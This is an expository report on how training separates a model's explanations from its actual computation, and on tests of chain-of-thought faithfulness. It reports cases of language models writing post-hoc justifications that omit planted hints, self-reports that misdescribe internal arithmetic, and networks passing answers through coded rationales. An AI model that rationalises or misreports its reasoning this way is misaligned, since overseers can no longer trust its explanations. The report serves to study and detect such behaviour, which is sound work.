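# How training separates a model's explanations from its actual computation when nobody intends it

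## What it means for an explanation and a computation to come apart

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account of why the model produced a particular output. It may consist of highlighted words, named concepts, a written chain of reasoning, or the model's reply when someone asks how it reached that output. The mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces the output. An explanation does not match the mechanism when it describes the mechanism wrongly or leaves out something that mattered. Ordinary training can cause this mismatch even when no attacker interferes and nobody wants to hide anything. Drift is a mismatch that grows during training.

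Plenty of research depends on a model's explanations matching its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chains of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. In 217 of the papers, a method or a safety argument would fail if that text misdescribed the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

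### What each kind of explanation claims

A rationale is the part of an input that a model selects as the basis of its answer, such as the words "dull" and "far too long" in a film review. Other methods highlight words after the model has answered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes how these methods score each token (a word or piece of a word) for its importance to the answer. Either kind of highlight amounts to a causal claim that the model relied on these words and would have answered much the same without the others.

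An explanation can also name a higher-level concept. A bird classifier's answer might come with the label "webbed feet", which implies that webbed feet made a difference to the answer. That can be false even if webbed feet and the answer "duck" tend to occur together. It can also be false if the network's internal activations hold information about feet, since a model can hold information that it never uses. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits this distinction between holding and using information to causal mediation analysis.

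A chain of thought suggests that the model worked through the written steps to reach its answer. Sun writes the process as two draws from the model's probability distribution, with x the question, r the reasoning and ŷ the answer:

r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r)

In the second draw, the model samples its answer from p(ŷ | x, r), which conditions on the question x as well as the written steps r. This distribution can be the same for every r, in which case the model computes its answer from the question alone and the steps have no effect. This is skip-step reasoning; in stepwise reasoning, the answer comes from the written step. A correct chain doesn't show which kind of reasoning the model used. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that every step can be right without the answer depending on any of them. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the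 term post-hoc reasoning for steps that a model constructs to justify an answer already fixed.

A self-report is what a model says when asked about its own reasons, states or behaviour. A self-report given after an answer cannot have influenced that answer, so its accuracy depends on whether the model can recover what happened earlier. Barez and colleagues describe a case that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined features that calculate with features resembling a lookup table, for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When the researchers asked for its method, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup table. Under the standard in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a self-report should mention a factor if and only if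 it influences the decision.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing two existing terms, "faithful" and "plausible". An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the mechanism and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can be either without being the other. One of their cases is a system with an extra component, trained on explanations that people wrote, that writes a justification for each decision. Training makes the component better at producing what a person would say in support of the decision, but does nothing to connect that justification to how the system made the decision.

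An explanation can also help users without matching the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heat-maps and make better decisions, even though every heat-map is false about what the model relied on. Human ratings are also unreliable evidence of a match, because raters would already have to understand the computation to judge whether an explanation matched it. A false explanation does the most harm when someone acts on it, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with a convincing but false account of the reasons.

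They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will find an input that exposes the loss. Barez and colleagues give three conditions that a chain of thought must still meet. Suppose a model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and it writes that the hypotenuse is 13 and the perimeter 30. First, the steps must be causally relevant. If the model would still answer 30 after "the hypotenuse is 13" was replaced with its negation, that step did not affect the answer. Second, the answer must depend on the steps. This condition would fail if the prompt falsely gave the perimeter as 32 and the model copied that number without mentioning where it came from. Third, the chain must be complete, meaning it includes every factor critical to the answer,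 though it may omit the rest of the computation.

Barez and colleagues add soundness, meaning correct reasoning, which fits less well. As they partly concede, a model that accurately writes down its bad reasoning has given a faithful explanation.

### Why training leaves room for a gap

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this process for language models. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains further on smaller, chosen datasets. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own outputs and receives a reward for desirable ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, for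 instance on the answer to a maths problem. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) summarises the stages by what each one maximises. Pretraining maximises the likelihood of a large corpus, fine-tuning the likelihood of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning a single number that scores the model's own outputs. None of these quantities includes the computation that produces the model's output. Where the training text contains explanations, pretraining and fine-tuning push the model to write what the text's author wrote, while a reward either scores an explanation as text or ignores it.

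Two models can score equally well and work differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Infections grow exponentially at first, at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Researchers can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A growth rate of 0.2 a day could come from a β of 0.3 with a ten-day infection (0.3 − 0.1) or a β of 0.7 with a two-day infection (0.7 − 0.5). Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the ten-day version predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the two-day version predicts under 5%.

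In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A copy that scores 0% on these pairs behaves as though shared words were enough for one sentence to imply another. This is an inference from behaviour, but it is hard to see how one account of the reasoning could be faithful for all 100 copies.

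That is a problem for the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption. It may hold if the predictions have to match on every possible input, but no ordinary test set comes close to covering them all.

A more basic objection is that a network may not have a single mechanism to describe. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation, and several incompatible ones passed the field's own tests perfectly. On larger tasks, the answer can also depend on how abstractly the mechanism is described. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023)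 reports that networks trained on the same clock-style arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) learn qualitatively different algorithms depending on their width and attention strength. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm.

These results count heavily against any claim to have found *the* algorithm inside a model, but less against the more modest claims that most explanations make. Even if many algorithms fit the network, we can still check whether the background of a photograph changed the model's answer by changing the background.

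Explanations also differ from computation in form. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process information along many routes at once, while text sets out one step after another. Barez and colleagues argue that a single narrative can therefore capture at most one of several routes to an answer. In their example, a model solving 24 ÷ 3 may recall the fact, recognise the multiplication table and compute the division in parallel. The direct evidence comes mostly from small models such as Llama-2 7B, and they conjecture that the same holds for large ones. If that is right, explanations are somewhat incomplete even before any particular training pressure makes them more so.

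### Two features that agree in 95% of cases

Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. Each answer comes with a highlight on the bird as its explanation. The table compares three classifiers whose answers could all come with that highlight. The first uses only the background. The second uses only the bird and misclassifies it 5% of the time, whatever the background. The third gives both cues equal weight and chooses at random when they conflict.

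| What the classifier uses | Correct when background matches bird | Correct when it does not | Accuracy at 95% matching | Accuracy at 50% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Bird only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Both equally | 97.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 72.5% |

Highlighting the bird is a faithful explanation for the classifier that uses only the bird, a false one for the classifier that uses only the background, and an incomplete one for the classifier that uses both. All three are 95% accurate, and they remain so however many new photographs are collected in the same way. Their accuracies differ only on photographs in which bird and background are mismatched more often.

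A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background also have the same loss if each puts 95% confidence in every answer. Their average cross-entropy loss is then −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.199. The mixture, with well-calibrated confidence, can reach about 0.083 because it can be nearly certain when the cues agree. Training therefore favors keeping the background in use. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

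The example has a real counterpart in Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water and land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training images in each class have the matching background, but the test set is split evenly. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) used a version with 4,555 matching training images and 240 mismatched ones. A standard image classifier reached 93.6% accuracy on the test set, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Removing the mismatched images from training lowered these figures to 68.4% and 33.4%.

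When the training data included the mismatched images, the network behaved as if it used both the bird and the background, but relied more on the bird. Without those images, it relied heavily on the background. The experiment included no explanations, so it supports only the half of the example about the mechanism. Roder and Schweighofer also mention a common practice of weighting test accuracy by how frequent each combination was in training. This gives the mismatched cases little weight and so hides the failure that the even split reveals.

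### What counts as unintended

A gap between a model's explanation and its computation is unintended when nobody chose the training objective, the data or the instructions in order to produce it. This excludes deliberately manipulated explanations. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg cite Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who used adversarial training to build models that mimic another model's predictions while giving different explanations. These models show how much explanations can differ when predictions are similar, but they were trained to produce that difference. The definition also excludes models trained or prompted to conceal something.

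This report covers experiments in which researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it, because the researchers don't intend the omission even though they plant the hint deliberately. It also covers cases where developers discourage certain wording in the reasoning text for some other purpose, and the model keeps doing what that wording described.

The definition concerns what people intended and leaves open whether a model can have intentions of its own. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether language models can deceive, because internal intent is hard to establish. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) applies the term "deception" more freely, and its taxonomy includes unfaithful chains of thought, even those that arise on realistic prompts with no planted bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild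 Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents such cases, in which a model leans towards answering yes or no and justifies its answers to related questions with contradictory reasons. Nobody trained the models to do this, so these cases belong in this report whether or not they are called deception.

Researchers have traced unintended gaps between a model's explanations and its computation to three causes. One is that the data may offer an easier way to get the answer than the method people expect, while the explanation still describes the expected method. In Waterbirds, for example, a model can use the background to classify the bird.

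Developers sometimes jointly train a selector network, which picks the rationale, and a predictor network, which answers from that rationale alone. The two networks can learn to pass the answer in code. For example, the selector might pick "the" from every favourable film review and "a" from every hostile one. The predictor then answers correctly from a word that carries no evidence about the film.

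Training can also shape the explanation indirectly. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the text a model produces, without access to the computation behind it. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), rewarding the reasoning and answer together therefore favours fluent, confident rationalisation over an honest account. Even a reward that depends only on the final answer changes the weights that produce the reasoning.

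## Choosing a test of faithfulness

As the waterbird classifiers illustrated, neither a model's accuracy nor a close reading of its explanation shows whether the explanation is faithful. Researchers instead edit the reasoning text or plant a hint in the prompt and observe the effect, or they check whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior.

### Editing the reasoning text

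Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised four edits that later studies still use. They had a 175-billion-parameter assistant answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions with a chain of thought, then altered each chain and asked for the answer again.

The truncation test cuts the chain of thought after each sentence in turn. If the model gives the same final answer with none of the sentences, the reasoning did not change that answer. In the mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence to include an error, and the tested model continues from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, which makes 7.2% of the population. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, but chose 4.67% because 6% was not among the options.

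The paraphrase test rewords the start of the chain and lets the model write the rest. If the chain is faithful, the answer should stay the same, since a changed answer would suggest that the exact wording carries hidden information. The filler test replaces the whole chain with dots to see whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

How much the text mattered depended heavily on the task. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain at different points and measured how far, on average, agreement with the original answer fell below 100%. A truncation score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 and easy school science questions 0.02. Inserting mistakes gave a similar contrast, 0.52 against 0.07. Filler dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. How much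 the chain improved accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the truncation score was the second highest of the eight tasks.

If the answer changes to match an inserted mistake, the text affected the answer, but the test doesn't show what the text leaves out. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the text, or it may have detected the error or recomputed the missing step. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the input is unusual. Lanham and colleagues themselves point out that a chain written after the answer was settled could still be faithful if it happens to describe how the model settled it.

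In a newer variant, researchers change the model's weights by training it to forget the content of one written step, then check whether its answer changes. This tests the model's computation more directly, but only for knowledge that the chain of thought mentions.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published the experiment that made hint tests popular. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter, and when it was wrong, they still wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

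*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher asks a question and records the model's answer, then picks one of the other options at random and asks again, adding a hint for that option such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". The score is the share of cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint, out of those in which the model switches to the hinted option. If 1,000 questions produce 200 switches and 50 of those chains mention the professor, the score is 25%, and the other 800 questions are not counted.

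Models now acknowledge hints far more often than in 2023, though the rate varies. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues (cited in Barez and colleagues), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that influenced its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people.

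The result also depends on which part of the output the researcher checks. A keyword search found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hints.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the same data give a rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, depending on how strict the classifier is, and recommends using at least two classifiers and publishing the range. A classifier can agree with human readers on most chains and still identify mentions poorly. Zaman and Srivastava's classifier agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported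 were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. This can happen when mentions are rare, because a classifier can be right about most chains by reporting no mention.

A hint test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. A low rate of disclosure is evidence of incomplete explanations, but a high rate doesn't show that the rest of the chain of thought is accurate or that the model would disclose some other influence, such as a patient's race. To avoid relying on a planted influence, researchers can look for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* does. Models trained to reason at length did better on that test but still sometimes failed it.

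### Can a chain be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava think hint tests don't distinguish incomplete chains of thought from unfaithful ones. They argue that every chain of thought has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete even though everything in it is true. They offer two experiments as evidence.

In one experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If n chains switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, the chance came close to 0.9 at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models, and hardly rose for any of the three models when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black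 squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many chains that didn't mention the hint left it out only for brevity, since genuine unfaithfulness would not disappear with more samples.

The shape of these curves is weak evidence about why a chain omits the hint. If each chain independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If the chance per chain is 0.1%, it is under 2%. Differences in how often single chains mention the hint would therefore produce both the steep curves and the flat ones, whatever the reason for the omissions. A user also normally reads only one chain.

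The other experiment is more informative. It uses causal mediation analysis to ask how much of the hint's influence passes through the chain. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option, and let the "hinted chain" be the one it wrote after seeing the hint. Averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

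Suppose p starts at 0.10, rises to 0.30 when only the prompt changes, and rises to 0.50 when only the chain changes. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.40. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains never mentioned the hint. Results for two larger models were more mixed.

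So these silent chains did affect the models' answers, but an indirect effect doesn't make a chain faithful. If the hint leads a model to write a specious argument for C, pasting that argument into a prompt without the hint will also push the model towards C.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. Their completeness condition also supports the hint test, since a hint that reverses the answer is surely a critical factor. Which side is right depends on what the reader needs to know. If the reader wants to know whether the professor's opinion swayed the model, an explanation that omits it is misleading, even if there was a good reason for the omission. To find out whether the written steps contributed to the answer, the reader should edit the steps.

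### Predicting the model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model says a patient probably has heart disease and cites the patient's age. An observer who reads this should be better at guessing what the model will say about a younger but otherwise identical patient.

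The observer in their experiment was another language model, the predictor. It saw the original question, the tested model's answer and a slightly different question, and it predicted the tested model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room that was left:

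NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the gain in a predictor's accuracy from seeing explanations, divided by the largest gain possible. If the predictor is right on 800 of 1,000 questions without explanations and 850 with them, the gain is 0.05 and the NSG is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. If it goes from 950 to 960, the gain is only 0.01 but the NSG is still 20%. That 20% comes from just ten questions, so small samples give erratic scores when starting accuracy is this high. NSG also doesn't show how many predictions the explanations made worse. A net improvement of 50 could mean that they corrected 70 predictions and spoiled 20.

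They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

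Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men. Overall, though, misleading explanations had little to do with hiding social bias. In an income-prediction task, a change in education level made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference.

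A false explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose the waterbird classifier that uses only the background comes with an explanation that attributes its answers to the bird. An observer who believes the explanation will predict the classifier correctly on 95% of ordinary photographs, because the bird and background match in those photographs. On a set with half the backgrounds mismatched, the same observer will be right only 50% of the time. The choice of new questions therefore matters as much as the formula. Mayne and colleagues take their questions from real records that differ in at most two features, which avoids medically absurd patients but can also preserve the correlations that let a false explanation pass.

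### Why the tests disagree

Editing the text measures whether the model uses it. The hint test measures whether the model discloses one known influence, and simulatability gain measures how much the explanation helps predict the model's behavior. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, as three imaginary models show.

| What the model does | Does editing the text change the answer? | Does the text disclose the hint? | Does the text help prediction? |
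|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, writes a false argument for it, and takes its answer from that argument | Yes | No | No, it misleads |
| Takes its answer straight from the hint and writes "the professor suggests C" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores the hint and does a sum step by step in the text | Yes | The test doesn't apply, as the answer never moves | Barely, if the observer can do sums |

Real chains behave this way too. Zaman and Srivastava took the chains that failed their hint test and replaced each with dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. At least half of that model's eligible chains contained a step that mattered, according to the weight-editing test.

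Training a model to do better on one test often improves its results on others, but not always. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to score well on a single test. Training on one text-editing test improved results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Training on the weight-editing test improved results on the other tests more often, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The tests evidently have something in common, but a developer who reports an improvement on one test has not shown that the model is more faithful in general.

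### When a score mostly measures accuracy

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the chain seemed to make no difference. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, noticed that a weak model can get a high share by picking the same letter every time. They therefore divided the share by how often the model keeps the same letter when it answers without a chain and the options are shuffled.

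The correction separates a model that always answers A from one that knows every answer, but it also makes the score rise with knowledge. On questions with four options, both models give the same answer with and without a chain of thought 100% of the time. The first also keeps its letter 100% of the time after the options are shuffled, so its corrected score is 1.00/1.00, or 1. The second keeps its letter only when the right option happens to stay in place, a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 1.00/0.25, or 4. Across their models and benchmarks, Bentham and colleagues found that accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% before the correction. They doubt that the measure is a valid test of faithfulness.

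The same problem affects attempts to pick out individual unfaithful chains. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared several detectors with the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, on chains from four models. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5. Flagging chains with wrong answers as unfaithful scored about 0.70, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. The results changed when they analysed right and wrong answers separately.

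| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each step and measure the effect on the answer | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Check whether each step follows from the earlier ones | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Ask GPT-4o-mini to rate the chain | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, and the language model's ratings were also less reliable. An auditor who relies on the metrics could not tell whether the explanation for a wrong answer was faithful.

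When the model's answer was right, step removal did worse than chance, tending to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can rebuild the answer after losing a step, so the test marks its chain as unfaithful. An argument built around a predetermined answer may fail when a step is removed, so the test marks it as faithful.

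Some of this may come from the labels. The annotators could probably see which answers were wrong, and in an earlier version of the dataset, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, rather than 69%. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest ability to detect unfaithful errors. And the labels are human ratings of faithfulness, so a metric that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. The step-removal result did recur on chains that the researchers selected without annotators, by planting hints. But those chains came from problems the model had first failed, and the comparison chains came from problems it had solved, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

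Inconsistent answers can distort hint tests too. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong at first and right after a hint. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Their hints pointed to the right answer, and a model is more likely to switch to that by chance than to a randomly chosen wrong option. Repeated sampling is still a sensible control. If a model picks C in 10% of attempts without the hint and 60% with it, up to a sixth of the hinted C answers might have occurred anyway. Studies should also report results for right and wrong answers separately.

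### Calibrating a test on a known mechanism

A test of faithfulness needs checking on cases where the true mechanism is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, came close to this by editing what models believe. They might lead one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one copy is false for the other. They then counted how often a test gave the faithful explanation the higher score:

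D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Random guessing scores 0.5. On two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, all seven tests often did no better than that. Tests that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only a yes or no. A remaining weakness is that the edited model may not reason from the edited fact.

With a smaller model and a simpler task, a researcher can build in a known mechanism. A two-step arithmetic problem is enough, such as (3 + 4) × 2 with the written step "3 + 4 = 7, so 7 × 2".

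1. Build a stepwise system and a skip-step system. In the stepwise system, one copy of the model writes the step, and a fresh copy receives only that text and answers. In the skip-step system, the second copy receives only the question. The copies must be separate, because within a single run the model's activations at the written step can carry the question along. Keep the sums on which both systems produce the same text and answer, so that reading cannot tell them apart.
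2. Add a system that answers from the text when the text is complete and from the question when a step is missing. It uses its reasoning, yet step removal should wrongly suggest that it doesn't. This shows how badly a test handles a model that can rebuild its own steps.
3. Mix the stepwise and skip-step systems in known proportions. If 30% of the answers come from the text, a good test of causal use should return something near 30%.
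4. For a hint test, make the system adopt the hinted answer on a known share of questions and mention the hint in a known share of those. For simulatability, use a classifier with a known rule, and compare a true explanation with a false one as the share of mismatched cases rises.
5. Include equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each system, then calculate D separately for each. With 200 pairs, a test that guesses will land between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of trials, so a result of 0.55 means little.

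Failure on such simple systems is a good reason to drop a test, but success is weaker evidence that the test works, because artificial cases can be easier than natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues found that classifiers reading a model's activations could recognise rationalisations the model had written on instruction, but did not transfer to chains of thought that people had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on hint-induced cases sometimes did transfer. This is a reason to calibrate a test on several kinds of constructed case, including some in which nobody told the model to rationalise.

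## Checking the data for shortcuts the explanation leaves out

Training data can contain shortcuts that nobody planted, so a hint test would miss them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. An auditor has to start from the data to find out whether a model's explanations leave out such a shortcut.

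### How training comes to prefer a shortcut

Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the better the model already does on an example, the less that example changes the weights. If the model gives probability p to the right answer, the change is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 50 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Once the model can get an example right using one feature, it therefore learns little about any other feature from that example.

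In a simplified example, 95 of 100 waterbird photographs have a matching background, and the bird's shape always gives the right answer. At the start, each photograph pushes the network towards using the shape with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 50. Once the network answers from the background with 95% confidence, each matching photograph pushes with a strength of 0.05 and each mismatched one with 0.95. The total is then 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, and half of it comes from the five mismatched photographs. Without those five, the network can become ever more confident in the background, and the push towards using the shape shrinks towards zero. This fits Roder and Schweighofer's result that accuracy on the worst combination more than halved when they removed the mismatched images.

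*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that the most frequent feature slows the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Strengthening one feature in the data makes the trained network respond less to the other. The paper proves this for two coupled features in very wide networks with two classes. In its small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.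 Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising large outputs did, because it stops the network from becoming so confident in one feature that no error is left to learn from.

Networks also tend to rely on simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces its decision boundary needs. In their synthetic data, one feature separated the classes with a single cut, while the others each split them into alternating bands that took several cuts to separate. Each feature alone could predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which destroys its connection to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple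 feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them.

The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95%, but they reached 100% when the training data didn't include it.

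These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that models rely on real shortcuts because they are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work used such pasted-together images because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They define one and show that networks with one hidden layer have the bias. On Waterbirds, the network behaved as though it used both bird and background, so the bias is not always this extreme. Tuning a model for lower test loss does not protect against reliance on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports a range of settings in which stronger regularisation reduced test loss but increased the model's dependence on the spurious feature.

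### When heatmaps reveal the shortcut

The best-known success of heatmaps comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a deep network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The researchers made heatmaps for individual answers using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the pixels. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

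Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" answer but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

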